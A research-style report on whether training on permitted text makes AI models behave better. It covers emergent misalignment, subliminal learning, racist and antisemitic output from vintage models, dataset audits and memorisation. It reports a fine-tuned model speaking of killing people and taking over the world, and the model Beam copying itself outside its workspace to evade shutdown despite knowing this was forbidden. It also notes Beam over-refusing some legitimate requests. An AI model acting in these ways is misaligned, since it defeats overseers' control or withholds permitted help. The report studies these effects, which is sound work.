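Post-training can also worsen a model's conduct in ways that the data don't obviously suggest. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on programming answers containing security holes that the user had not asked for. The model then gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to programming, including statements about killing people and taking over the world. Tice and colleagues' documents about good AI behaviour did not prevent this effect, known as emergent misalignment. The model gave such answers 20% of the time on eight questions that the team had selected for interesting results, and 6% of the time on 48 questions chosen in advance. The 6% figure is the better estimate.

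The team was entitled to use its training data, but one of its controls shows that this had little to do with the result. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that the effect largely disappeared when the same insecure code was presented as material for a security course. The two datasets differed in whether the code answered the user's request or went against it, but the code itself and its legal status were the same. A permission filter would therefore have treated both datasets alike, as would a content filter that examined only the code.

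Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models. They trained one copy of each open model on insecure code and another on secure code, then had both complete 240 sentences. One began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The secure copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote "end the friendship", while the insecure copy described threatening the person with a gun and shooting them. A separate model scored each answer from 0 to 10 for good conduct. The table shows how many points lower the insecure copy scored, for the five open models with a statistically significant difference in at least one of two training runs.

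| Model | Weights | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

The effect appeared again in GPT-4o. Schreiber and Goldstein call it consistent in only two of the 12 open models, because they required it to be significant in both runs. It may be more common than that, since Llama's 0.99 did not count but Qwen's similar 1.02 did. Larger models were more susceptible.

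The bad conduct usually appeared late in training, after the model had learned most of the task. In five of the seven runs that showed the effect, the researchers could have stopped when the model had learned at least 90% of the task and was not yet significantly worse than the secure copy, although a small difference could have gone unnoticed. Stopping early is still a simple precaution for any developer who can test a model during training.

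Researchers disagree about why such narrow training has broad effects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* attributes these effects to a small set of directions in the model's activations that exist before fine-tuning. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to an untouched model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found no general direction that carried over between models. In their experiments, answers to a test question were worse the more closely the base model's representation of the question resembled the training data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that each explanation rests on different data, models and training methods, so nobody can yet test them against one another. Orgad and colleagues'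 results favour some shared mechanism, because removing weights identified from one subject usually reduced the misalignment caused by training on another.

These experiments rule out the idea that a developer can make a model safe by securing the rights to all its training data. But they used a few thousand examples at the end of training, so they don't show that the same code would have such an effect if it were scattered through trillions of pretraining tokens.

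### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a model can pick up a trait from data that don't mention it. Developers often train one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. In a typical experiment, the researchers tell the teacher that it loves owls and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They keep only the correctly formatted numbers and train the student on those. The student then names owls more often when asked for its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning and reported that misaligned behaviour can be passed on in the same way.

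*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated the animal experiment and extended it to actors, politicians and chess moves. Each student was trained on 10,000 completions. One Qwen student named Donald Trump in about 78% of its answers after training on output from a teacher instructed to prefer him, compared with 0.06% for a student whose teacher had no such instruction. But the effect was uneven. Qwen students became less likely to name dogs, elephants and tigers after training on lists from teachers that favoured them, and Ministral students showed almost no effect.

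Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish the panda-preferring teacher's number sequences from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance, so a filter would have had little to detect. Ordinary prose can transmit preferences too. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a student acquired them from a teacher's faithful paraphrases of unrelated text, though strongly for only two of the five animals tested.

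This is probably because the student and teacher usually start from the same weights. Training the student to imitate the teacher on any subject then moves its weights towards the teacher's, which also changes how it behaves on other subjects. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that the effect is most consistent between models with the same origin, though recent work has found transfer between models with different origins when the requests cover many subjects.

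It is unclear how far the effect extends beyond these experiments. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a method that trains small add-on matrices instead of all the weights. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, and van der Weijden and colleagues used LoRA, so their results can't settle whether LoRA is the cause. They also tested only preferences, such as a liking for pandas, so the evidence is weaker for harmful traits.

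Still, a list of numbers from a developer's own model raises no copyright or consent issue and contains nothing a content filter would remove. A developer who wants to avoid this risk needs to know which model produced the data and how that model behaved. A record of origin is directly useful for safety here, even though it doesn't cover permission. The risk also applies to permitted-text models whose makers use another model's output in post-training, but it is probably smaller if the two models have different origins.

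### Using both

Beam shows how a developer can combine filtering with post-training, and what happens when the filter covers only some harms. Before pretraining, Reflection AI removed duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal details, as well as malware source code and similar material. It says filters tailored to individual harms will come in future.

Beam's safety in biology therefore depends heavily on its refusals. It scored 61% on a test of laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens, the highest of 13 open models, while the median expert scored below 31% on questions in their own field. Someone who removed the refusals could use that knowledge. Reflection AI rates the biological risk as limited despite this knowledge, mainly because it judges that Beam adds little to the danger that comparable open models already pose.

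Beam outperformed the other Western open models on a set of security challenges, even though its training data excluded malware. This may be because ordinary programming skill is enough for many of the challenges.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests also doesn't cover everything it might do when working alone. In simulated tests, Beam never resisted being shut down. But in one scenario, it learned that it would be shut down before finishing a job and began copying itself to an outside workspace so the copy could finish the work. Its written reasoning usually acknowledged that this was not allowed.

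A company that hosts its own model, unlike the developer of an open model, could filter dangerous biology out of the pretraining text, then let vetted scientists use the model with a database that contains the missing material. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this because their filtered models could still use facts supplied in the prompt. For everyone else, the company would use post-training to make the model refuse dangerous requests.

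| | Content filtering before pretraining | Post-training |
|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous knowledge** | Can prevent much of it. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models scored at chance on one biology test, but could use facts in the prompt. | Makes a model less willing to share it. Beam refuses many biology requests but still has the knowledge. |
| **Harmful propensity** | Mixed results. Removing toxic text makes base models politer, but can make them easier to misuse later. | Strong effect at release. Beam refused or redirected 94.7% of clearly harmful requests, but also refused some legitimate ones. |
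| **Cost** | The filter is cheap: O'Brien and colleagues' took a day and a half on 80 processors. Changing it means pretraining again. | Much cheaper to repeat than pretraining, but needs good examples, reliable judges and repeated testing. |
| **Durability** | Better for knowledge. The biology filter withstood 10,000 steps of one attack, though retraining remains affordable. | Often poor in open models. A few dozen steps can undo it, and harmless training can weaken it. |
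| **Ease of correction after release** | Adding missing knowledge is easy. Removing text that the filter missed requires new pretraining or a later safeguard. | Fairly easy if the company hosts the model. If the weights are public, it can release a new version but cannot recall old copies. |

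## What models trained on permitted text produce

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose training text by its subject or tone. Several developers have trained models on text they chose because its use was permitted, and those models' output is more direct evidence on whether good provenance leads to good conduct. It is also harder to interpret, because the developers were not running an experiment, and their models differ from ordinary ones in age, size and language as well as in the legal status of their text.

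### Models of old print

The simplest way to avoid copyright problems is to train on text whose copyright has expired. Developers call the results vintage models, a phrase from the AI researcher Owain Evans. One of the largest, talkie, came out in April 2026 and has 13 billion weights. *Introducing talkie*, by its makers Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), lists its sources as books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions, nearly all in English and from before 1931. Duvenaud said on the podcast *Hard Fork* that 1931 was the latest cutoff with "almost zero legal headaches".

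Polay, Farr and Jack (2026), in *The Archive is Not a Toy*, asked talkie's chat version whether it would let a black professor teach its child. It said no, recommended segregation, and added that black professors should teach only black pupils. In another reply it called women intellectually inferior to men. The makers had warned that talkie would reflect its sources' values and could offend people. After the release they added Qwen3Guard, a model that screens the chat and hides flagged answers until the user clicks a button. The version that users run on their own computers lacks this screen.

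Polay and colleagues blame the bigotry on the choice of text. White, male and wealthy writers probably dominate the period's English print, and libraries digitised only part of it. Five months before the release, Farr met two of the makers and asked what they would include and how they would acknowledge the gaps. The three critics think the makers might have reduced the bigotry by listening.

Adding more women's letters and more Black newspapers to the collection would probably not have helped much, since it would still contain the racist editorials.

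Polay and colleagues concede that much of the missing material is not machine-readable. Removing or rewriting the editorials would probably have done more.

The critics' other, stronger complaint is that a chatbot presenting itself as a voice from 1930 invites people to mistake the opinions of a narrow elite for what everyone then believed. Labelling an answer "potentially inappropriate" doesn't correct that mistake, and the critics would prefer a warning that the answer reflects, at best, a narrow view of the past. The makers had already influenced the result by choosing the sources and by having a modern model judge talkie's answers, yet they described adding safeguards in post-training as putting "their thumb on the scale".

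TypewriterLM has an earlier cut-off. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) describe training the 7.24-billion-parameter model on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913, nearly 98% of them from books in Harvard's library. Their tests cover general ability, following instructions and knowledge of historical events, but not harmful output. They acknowledge that the model may offend people and promise warnings and guardrails with future releases. They also suspect that modern social values may have leaked into the model, and note that checking would require eliciting and judging particular answers. Testing for the prejudices of the period would require the same work.

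Filtering by date is also an imperfect way to select permitted text. Talkie can give some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations, despite a classifier meant to remove anachronistic documents. Luo and colleagues traced information about the 1964 Civil Rights Act in their model's output to a long-running series that the library had dated by its first year. Some of this later text may still be in copyright, which slightly weakens the claim that these models were trained on permitted text.

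### Antisemitism in the Polish models

Kocur gives the most careful account of what a vintage model writes and why. The three Wieszcz-XIX models are small, with 47, 107 and 349 million weights, and can continue a passage but not chat. Kocur prompted the two larger ones with "The Jewish question in Galicia", a phrase common in newspapers of the time. The 107-million-weight model produced a stock figure of antisemitic writing, the Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The 349-million-weight model produced an imitation of a demographic study with made-up numbers, giving 700,000 foreign Jews and then, three lines later, putting the figure for the whole province at 82,000.

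According to Kocur, Polish print of the period contained a great deal of antisemitic, nationalist, colonial and misogynist writing, and the models learned to reproduce it. Nearly all the text came from the Internet Archive, and about 94% of the documents from that source are issues of periodicals, mostly from cities such as Kraków, Lwów and Warsaw. Kocur also removed all 331 documents that mentioned Hitler, to keep out later material. The models therefore learned antisemitism mainly from an older and quite ordinary press.

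A sample like the one about Galicia shows that a model can produce this kind of writing when someone raises the subject. It cannot show how often the model does so, or whether a modern model would do so less. The prompt was a phrase that hostile writers used, so a model that is good at matching the style of a text would probably continue it with hostility. When Kocur used a neutral opening, "We are informed from Warsaw that", the largest model wrote a birth notice.

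To estimate how often the largest model produces prejudiced text, Kocur had it write 2,577 continuations of prompts from documents that named no national, ethnic or religious group. A word list found such a group in 320 continuations, or 12.4%. Kocur read 32 of these in random order and judged three prejudiced. If the rest are similar, about 9% of the continuations that mention a group are prejudiced, or a little over 1% of all continuations. But with only 32 read, the true rate among those that mention a group could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 24%, and the word list may have missed some mentions.

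Using language models as judges didn't make the estimate more reliable. Five modern models applied the same written criterion to 301 continuations from an earlier version of the word list, and the highest rate of prejudice they reported was 6.3 times the lowest. The model being judged could have seemed fairly harmless or badly prejudiced, depending on which judge was used. Kocur also compared the Wieszcz models with two modern Polish models on vocabulary and spelling, but not on prejudice, so there is no baseline for the rate.

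Kocur argues that suppressing the prejudice would make the models less useful to historians, but recommends against offering them to the public as a chat service without a filter and a clear explanation. This seems right. Publishing the weights for research can be reasonable even when offering the same model as a public chat service would be careless, because a historian who studies the rhetoric of 1890 needs the model to reproduce it, while a teenager doing homework may mistake it for fact.

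### The talkie twins

Levine and colleagues also trained a modern twin of talkie on FineWeb, a collection of filtered web pages, using the same architecture and amount of computation. They hoped that comparing models trained on different sources would help explain models' behaviour and dispositions, as well as their abilities. The team offers the twin on talkie-lm, its page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, for "controlled comparisons between vintage and modern models".

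The team's reported comparisons measure ability. talkie did worse on knowledge tests, though the gap roughly halved once the team removed questions that would make no sense in 1930. The two models did about equally well on basic language and arithmetic. In a separate series of paired models, the vintage ones were much worse at programming. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the twins on harmful output.

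Such a comparison would be useful, but it would mostly measure the effect of the text's age. talkie would probably defend segregation more often. Its twin would probably be more help to someone who wanted to break into a computer or make a nerve agent, since chemists first made nerve agents in the 1930s, after talkie's cut-off. Neither result would have much to do with permission, because both would mostly reflect what people knew and thought acceptable when they wrote the text.

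The text also differs in quality. Every page in talkie's collection began as print, and older scanning software makes many mistakes. In the team's experiments, a model trained on such scans reached 30% of the performance of a model trained with the same amount of computation on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised this to 70%. If talkie gave a less useful answer to a dangerous question, the cause might be missing knowledge, garbled text or both.

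### Modern permitted collections

Some permitted text is recent. The Common Pile includes research papers, programming discussions, textbooks and transcripts of recent videos. It also includes patents from as early as 1782 and American court decisions from the past 365 years, so it still contains some of the attitudes of earlier centuries.

Kandpal and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models, called Comma, on the Common Pile to find out whether permitted text could produce a capable model. They judged the collection mainly by the ability of the models trained on it. Under matched conditions, models trained on the Common Pile performed substantially better than models trained on two other permitted collections, Common Corpus and KL3M. This is good evidence that the collection is useful, but a more capable model could be either safer or more dangerous.

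KL3M uses a stricter standard of permission, which excludes even text under the licence that Wikipedia uses. That licence lets people reuse a text if they share their own version on the same terms. According to Kandpal and colleagues, excluding it leaves almost nothing but government documents. A model trained on them has presumably been exposed to few playground insults, but also to little ordinary conversation. Government documents can also contain dangerous details, since an agency that regulates a poison has to describe it.

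*Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) is subtitled "The Largest Collection of Ethical Data for LLM Pre-Training". The collection has about two trillion tokens in many languages, most of them in the public domain. The team trained models with 350 million and 1.2 billion parameters on it and tested them on grammar, choosing the right ending for a story, and recognising causes and effects.

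The larger model scored 79.7% on grammar, about the same as Google's similarly sized Gemma 3 at 79.9%. On a test of choosing the right ending to a story, where guessing would score 50%, it scored 52.6% and Gemma scored 59.4%. None of these tests could measure whether a model insults people or helps someone poison others. The story scores also suggest that a reassuring safety test result would mean little for models this weak, because a model that can barely follow a story would struggle to explain a dangerous procedure.

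Langlais and colleagues, who made Common Corpus, write that many of its old books and newspapers fall short of modern ethical standards, and that models trained on them would reproduce harmful language. They therefore built a classifier to filter the public-domain text. Their decision to filter ethically sourced text is evidence against treating "ethical data" as a guarantee of how a model will behave.

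### Why old text needed its own classifier

In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) explain why they could not use an existing toxicity classifier. Developers usually train these tools on web pages, and the one the team tried did badly on old scans. It gave high toxicity scores to passages with many capital letters and to words such as "army" and "fear". Lists of banned words also fail, because words can have harmless meanings in older texts. In one set of historical newspapers, "bitch" always meant a female dog or other animal. Discarding every flagged page is also harder to justify, because there is much less public-domain text than web text.

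The team scored 15 passages by hand and used them to choose a language model to score the rest. Claude 3 Haiku often scored too severely or refused, GPT-3.5 was too lenient, and Llama 3.1 came closest to the human scores. Llama then rated two million passages from 0 to 3 in five categories: race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, disability, and violence. Celadon, a smaller model the team trained on part of the results, scores 100,000 passages in 5 minutes on one processor, compared with nearly three and a half hours for Llama.

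The total score determines what happens to a passage.

| Total over the five categories | Treatment |
|---|---|
| 0 to 3, with no single score of 3 | Keep it unchanged |
| 4 to 6, or one score of 3 and nothing else | Have Llama 3.1 write a content warning |
| 7 or more | Have Llama 3.1 rewrite it |

Arnett and colleagues chose lenient thresholds to preserve the historical character of the text. Each category can contribute at most 3 points, so a passage must score in at least three categories before Llama rewrites it. An antisemitic pamphlet with the highest score for both race and religion, but none for violence, gender or disability, would total 6 and stay in the collection unchanged, with a warning attached.

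That may be a sensible choice, because Maini and colleagues' experiment suggested that a model benefits from harmful text with an explanation around it, and a warning provides some context. But Arnett and colleagues tested only how well Celadon agreed with Llama's scores, not whether a model trained on the treated text behaves better. The agreement was between 70% and 75% after adjusting for how rarely some scores occur. Llama's own scores were checked against 15 human judgements, which is very few for a collection in nine languages.

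### Apertus and retroactive objections

Apertus is by far the largest of the models here whose developers took owners' wishes into account. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes versions with 8 and 70 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages. The developers applied the opt-outs that websites displayed in January 2025 to older crawls too. If a newspaper's site allowed crawlers in 2018 but blocked them by January 2025, they left out the 2018 copy.

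This approach goes further than obeying the instructions that applied when a crawler visited. It still assumes permission when an owner has not objected, and it does not help an owner who first objected in March 2025. The developers also filtered the post-training data by licence, removed toxic text and personal details, and changed the training calculation to discourage memorisation.

Honouring opt-outs from scraping could make the remaining text better or worse. Langlais and colleagues cite an estimate that sites which now fully block scraping account for 5% of C4, a collection of cleaned-up web pages, and that high-quality sources are overrepresented among them. Losing careful journalism might leave a larger share of abusive text. But Longpre and colleagues found that selecting text for its resemblance to books and Wikipedia made a model's output more toxic, so losing high-quality sources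 could instead make output less toxic. The developers also removed toxic text, so the effect of the opt-outs can't be isolated by studying the finished model.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues treat testing as necessary even for a model trained on carefully sourced text. They ran safety benchmarks and drew up a harms test covering nine kinds of risk, including discrimination, exploitation, dangerous misinformation and poor responses to self-harm. They also found faults in existing safety tools, one of which wrongly detected a toxic response. They warn in an advisory that Apertus may still "generate toxic outputs" and that nobody should deploy it without further alignment and testing for the intended use.

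The later Apertus 1.5 fits this caution, since it did worse than a smaller Gemma model when Xu and colleagues tested both on unsafe requests involving images. This doesn't show that respecting opt-outs made Apertus less safe, because the two models' post-training also differed.

### Help from other models

A base model trained on old books can't hold a conversation until it is trained on example conversations. These often come from another model, whose developer did not restrict itself to permitted text. The chat version's conduct may then depend as much on that other model as on the books.

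Trip Venturella trained Mr. Chatterbox on 28,035 Victorian books from the British Library, about 2.93 billion tokens. In *Mr. Chatterbox is a (weak) Victorian-era ethically trained model*, Willison (2026) recounts how Venturella tried to teach it conversation from plays by Oscar Wilde and George Bernard Shaw, but they had too few exchanges. Dialogue from the books worked poorly. Venturella succeeded only with conversations generated by two commercial models, Claude Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. Willison thinks this weakens the claim that the model had no training inputs from after 1899.

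The model has 340 million weights, and Willison calls it "pretty terrible". In Luo and colleagues' test of historical knowledge, it gave a fully correct answer to one of 492 questions about events before its cut-off. It would be useless to a criminal because it is small and has learned very little. A model of the same size trained on the same amount of pirated text would presumably be useless too.

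talkie's makers tried harder to keep the present out. They built the first practice exchanges from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and guides to letter-writing. Then they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge talkie's answers, and over this training its average score for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they trained talkie on selected conversations between it and Claude Opus 4.6. An earlier, smaller talkie came out of the judging stage writing in the numbered lists of modern web articles. Modern habits clearly got through, but talkie still recommended segregation. Claude was scoring whether it followed instructions, which a polite racist can do.

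Luo and colleagues relied on modern models much less. Claude Opus wrote the questions for 1,000 examples, but the answers came from texts printed before 1913. Every word in an answer had to come from the source passage, apart from a short list of words such as "the" and "thou". The team then trained TypewriterLM itself to write questions for nearly 288,000 more answers, and used a language model to discard poor question-answer pairs.

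An automated judge preferred TypewriterLM's better version 46.5% of the time when comparing it with GPT-1900, a vintage model that learned from answers modern models had written freely. Avoiding such answers therefore seems to lower quality only slightly, although TypewriterLM probably benefited from being more than twice as large as GPT-1900.

Other models can also help prepare the collection itself. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to sort Chinese books by date, but none of Claude's writing entered the training text. Common Corpus used a model based on Meta's Llama 3 to correct scanning errors. On badly damaged pages this model in effect rewrites the text, so a few passages in the public-domain collection were partly written by a modern model.

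| Project | What the other model did | Its words in the training text? |
|---|---|---|
| Mr. Chatterbox | Claude Haiku and GPT-4o-mini wrote conversations | Yes |
| talkie, chat version | Claude judged answers and held conversations | Yes, in the conversations |
| TypewriterLM, chat versions | Claude Opus wrote 1,000 questions | Yes, but only in questions |
| Common Corpus | A model based on Llama 3 corrected scanning errors | Yes, as corrections and some rewriting |
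| Common Pile | Whisper, a speech-recognition model, transcribed videos | Yes, as transcripts of human speech |
| Lüshi-1840 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 sorted books by date | No |

Kandpal and colleagues deliberately left text generated by language models out of the Common Pile. People have published such text under open licences, but it isn't settled whether anyone can license the output of a model trained on unlicensed work. The Common Pile's Whisper transcripts raise the same problem to a much lesser degree, since Whisper mostly transcribes what a person said.

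Willison does not count talkie's chat version as fully "vegan" because Claude was used in training it. How much this matters depends on why someone wants permission. Anthropic supported the talkie project, so it presumably does not mind talkie learning from Claude. But Anthropic cannot consent on behalf of the writers whose work went into Claude, and someone who objects to the use of their work may object to talkie's chat version for the same reason.

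The helper model makes evidence about conduct harder to interpret. A chat version's politeness may come from Claude. If it behaves badly, the old books are the obvious explanation, but the subliminal learning experiments suggest that a helper can sometimes pass on traits that its text never mentions. Comparing base models avoids most of this problem.

### The missing matched comparison

No published study seems to compare licensed and unlicensed collections on harmful output while holding other conditions equal. Comparing the models described here is a poor substitute because they differ in too many other ways. They range from 47 million to 70 billion weights, and from under 3 billion training tokens to 15 trillion. Some were trained on Victorian novels and others on recent web pages. Their makers filtered out different material, and some gave their models no training in conversation. The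 evidence on conduct ranges from a few screenshots for talkie, to 32 readings by one person for Wieszcz-XIX, to formal benchmarks for Apertus.

Publicity also makes the comparison harder. A chatbot that defends segregation attracts more attention than the parliamentary debates in the Common Pile, so counting reported incidents would exaggerate the dangers of old text and understate those of models that few people have tried to provoke.

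A better study could start with one large collection of recent web pages and train three models on equal amounts of text from it. The first would use a random selection, the second only pages with an open licence, and the third unlicensed pages that matched the licensed ones in subject, style and date. All three would have the same architecture and post-training. Researchers would train each model more than once, then test for abusive language, compliance with harmful requests, dangerous knowledge and recitation of other people's work.

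A buyer could see what permission filtering does in practice by comparing the random and licensed models. The licensed model and its matched counterpart should barely differ on abuse and dangerous knowledge, because training uses the words and not their legal status. If a gap remained, the matching would most likely have missed some difference in content. Recitation is an exception, because its harm can depend on permission.

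Kandpal and colleagues have already trained models on several permitted collections under matched conditions, and measuring those models' conduct would cost far less than training new ones. Researchers could also give the same prompts to talkie's base model and its modern twin, both available to download. Human readers would need to judge a large share of the answers, because the five automated judges in Kocur's study disagreed widely.

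## What audits and tracing of training data show

Some outputs, such as a recited chapter of a living novelist's book or a sexual picture of a real woman, are harmful because the person concerned never agreed to them. The origin of the training data bears more directly on these outputs than on insults or weapons recipes.

### The audits of LAION-5B

The best-known audits of training data examine LAION-5B, a public dataset of image links and captions used to train early versions of Stable Diffusion. LAION, a German non-profit, published the dataset, and developers downloaded the images themselves.

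In *Multimodal datasets* (2021), Abeba Birhane and colleagues examined LAION-400M, a smaller predecessor of LAION-5B. They reported that searches for innocuous words connected with women returned pornography, and that the collection also contained images of rape and racist captions. In *Into the LAION's Den* (2023), Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues ran a hate-speech detector over captions from LAION-400M and from the English part of LAION-5B, which has about two billion entries. The rate of hateful captions was almost 12% higher in the larger collection.

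*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023) describes a search for sexual images of children by David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory. Viewing such images can be a crime, so Thiel relied largely on software that compares a picture's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. Thiel found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside checks confirmed 1,008. Fewer than one in a million entries were suspected, but the count is probably too low because many links were dead and fingerprints identify only images that have already been reported.

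LAION withdrew the collection that month. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from child-protection organisations and from Thiel's team. Around the same time, the company Runway took Stable Diffusion 1.5 off the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Neither step affected copies people had already downloaded.

The audits counted what was in the collection. None of the auditors trained one model with the material and another without it, so the counts don't measure how much the material affected what generators produce. The child abuse images made the collection harmful regardless of what the generators produced, because each new copy of such an image wrongs the child again.

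Deleting those images doesn't remove a generator's ability to make new ones. A generator trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult pornography may combine the two, even if the developer holds valid licences for both. Keeping one of these two kinds of image out of the training data is a better protection, and that means selecting data by its content rather than its licence.

### Faces and voices

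Copyright permission can also come from someone other than the person pictured. The photographer usually owns the copyright in a photograph, so copyright law may allow a man who took intimate pictures of a former girlfriend to license them without her agreement. A developer who checked only the licence would keep the pictures in the training data.

Imitating someone's face or voice often requires no training data about that person, because a user can upload a photograph to an image editor or give a voice generator a short recording. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could still use dangerous facts that appeared in the prompt, and an image editor can likewise alter a face that was never in its training data. Leaving a person out of the training data mainly protects them against requests that use only their name.

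The remaining protection has to come from the system's conduct. A voice service can ask for proof of the speaker's consent, and an image editor can refuse to undress people. Licensing every recording in its training data would not reduce a company's need for these checks.

### How much text models can recite

Memorised text is easier to measure. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that language models may memorise between 0.1% and 10% of the sequences they train on. These averages are of little use to an individual author because memorisation is very uneven.

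Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, therefore measured it book by book, for 200 books and 14 models. They took overlapping passages of 100 tokens, gave the model the first 50, and calculated the probability that it would produce the other 50 exactly:

p = p(x₅₁ | x₁, …, x₅₀) × p(x₅₂ | x₁, …, x₅₁) × … × p(x₁₀₀ | x₁, …, x₉₉)

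Even if the model gives each of 50 correct tokens a 90% chance, the probability p that it produces the whole passage is only 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The researchers counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1%, meaning the model would produce it at least once in a thousand attempts on average.

By this measure, most of the models had not memorised most of the books. But Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, had memorised *1984* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* almost entirely. Given only the first few words of the Harry Potter book's first chapter, it reproduced the whole book nearly word for word. The books came from Books3, a collection of pirated books that several developers used for training.

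A model can also produce a passage it has never seen, because some text is predictable. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, argue that researchers testing for memorization should always run the same test on similar text that cannot have been in the training data. They applied this check to an earlier method that searches for a short prompt that makes a model produce a given sentence. The method worked on a famous remark by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also on one that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training had ended.

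Tests for copying produce far more false positives when the target text is short. With 10-token targets, OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, correctly continued 7.54% of Wikipedia passages from its training data and 1.84% of passages outside it, so about a quarter of the apparent copying was a false positive. With 50-token targets, the rates were 0.74% for passages in the training data and 0.02% for those outside it.

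Comparing a passage's probability with that of similar unseen text can also reveal memorisation that would never appear in ordinary use. For some books, a 50-token passage had a probability of only 10⁻²⁷ but was still far likelier than comparable unseen text, which is evidence that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised it. Such a passage might matter to a court deciding whether the model itself contains a copy of the book, but it has almost no bearing on the model's conduct.

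### How often models recite text unprompted

Most tests of memorisation give the model the start of a training document, which few users do. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) compared this method with gentler prompts. They tested OLMo 3 32B, Comma, which is a model trained on permitted text, and a Danish model built on Comma. They then searched each model's full training data for matches with its outputs. The table gives the share of outputs that contained at least 50 consecutive tokens from the training data.

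| What the model received | Outputs with a long match |
|---|---|
| An everyday sentence | 0.4% to 0.9% |
| A sentence resembling the training data | 1.4% to 2.8% |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0% to 13.6% |
| No prompt at all | 1.9% to 41.4% |

The high figure of 41.4% is for OLMo 3, which mostly reproduced coding exercises and other code. Comma was trained on openly licensed text. When it ran without a prompt, about half of the long matches the researchers inspected were code and software licences it had memorised.

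Comma's openly licensed training data didn't prevent copying, though the licences made the copying less objectionable. Comma also recited passages that occur only once in its training data, so repetition doesn't fully explain the copying.

These were base models, and post-training could make copying more or less common. Comma and OLMo 3 also differ in size and in many other ways, so we can learn little about the effect of permission by comparing their copying rates.

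### Repetition and personal data

How often a passage appears in training data is still one of the main influences on whether a model memorises it. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, tested this by inserting passages into the data for models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights. They chose at random which passages to insert and how many times, up to 256, so they could separate the effect of repetition from that of a passage being simple or famous.

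Models memorised a passage better the more often it appeared relative to the size of the whole collection. A password that appears once is more likely to be memorised from a collection of 100 billion tokens than from one of 500 billion. The models could also forget text that appeared early in training and never again. Wei and colleagues recommend that developers dilute sensitive material in more text and put it early in training.

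Dilution is harder for a developer who uses only permitted text, because such text is so scarce that Kandpal and colleagues had to repeat some of it. Filtering for permission could therefore make privacy leaks more likely, although nobody seems to have measured this.

The inserted text included judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. These judgments are public, but they contain details about the lives of people who didn't choose to have them used as training data. The researchers also inserted conversations between characters with invented usernames and personalities. In early experiments, even small models trained on such conversations indirectly revealed the characters' personalities, which deleting names and phone numbers would not prevent.

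### The Goldfish loss

A developer can also reduce memorisation by changing the training calculation. The Goldfish loss, which the Apertus developers used, leaves some tokens out of the score:

L(θ) = −(1/|G|) Σᵢ Gᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁; θ)

Gᵢ is 1 if token i counts towards the loss and 0 if it doesn't, and |G| is the number of tokens that count. Apertus excluded 2% of tokens from the loss, or about ten in a 500-token passage. The model still uses these tokens as context for later ones, but it is never trained to predict them. If it starts to reproduce the passage, it has to predict each excluded token without that training, and a wrong prediction can lead the rest of the output away from the original.

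The gaps have to fall in the same places every time the passage appears, because otherwise the model would train on the missing tokens when it saw the passage again. The training software therefore runs the preceding 50 tokens through a hash function, which turns them into a number that determines whether to skip the next token. The same 50 tokens always lead to the same decision.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested this by adding passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books, to the training data up to 128 times each. They then gave the trained models the start of a passage and measured how closely the continuation matched the original, on a scale from 0 to 1. The 70-billion-weight model had memorised almost nothing. With the usual way of choosing tokens, it scored 0.178 on passages absent from its training data and 0.188 on those included 128 times.

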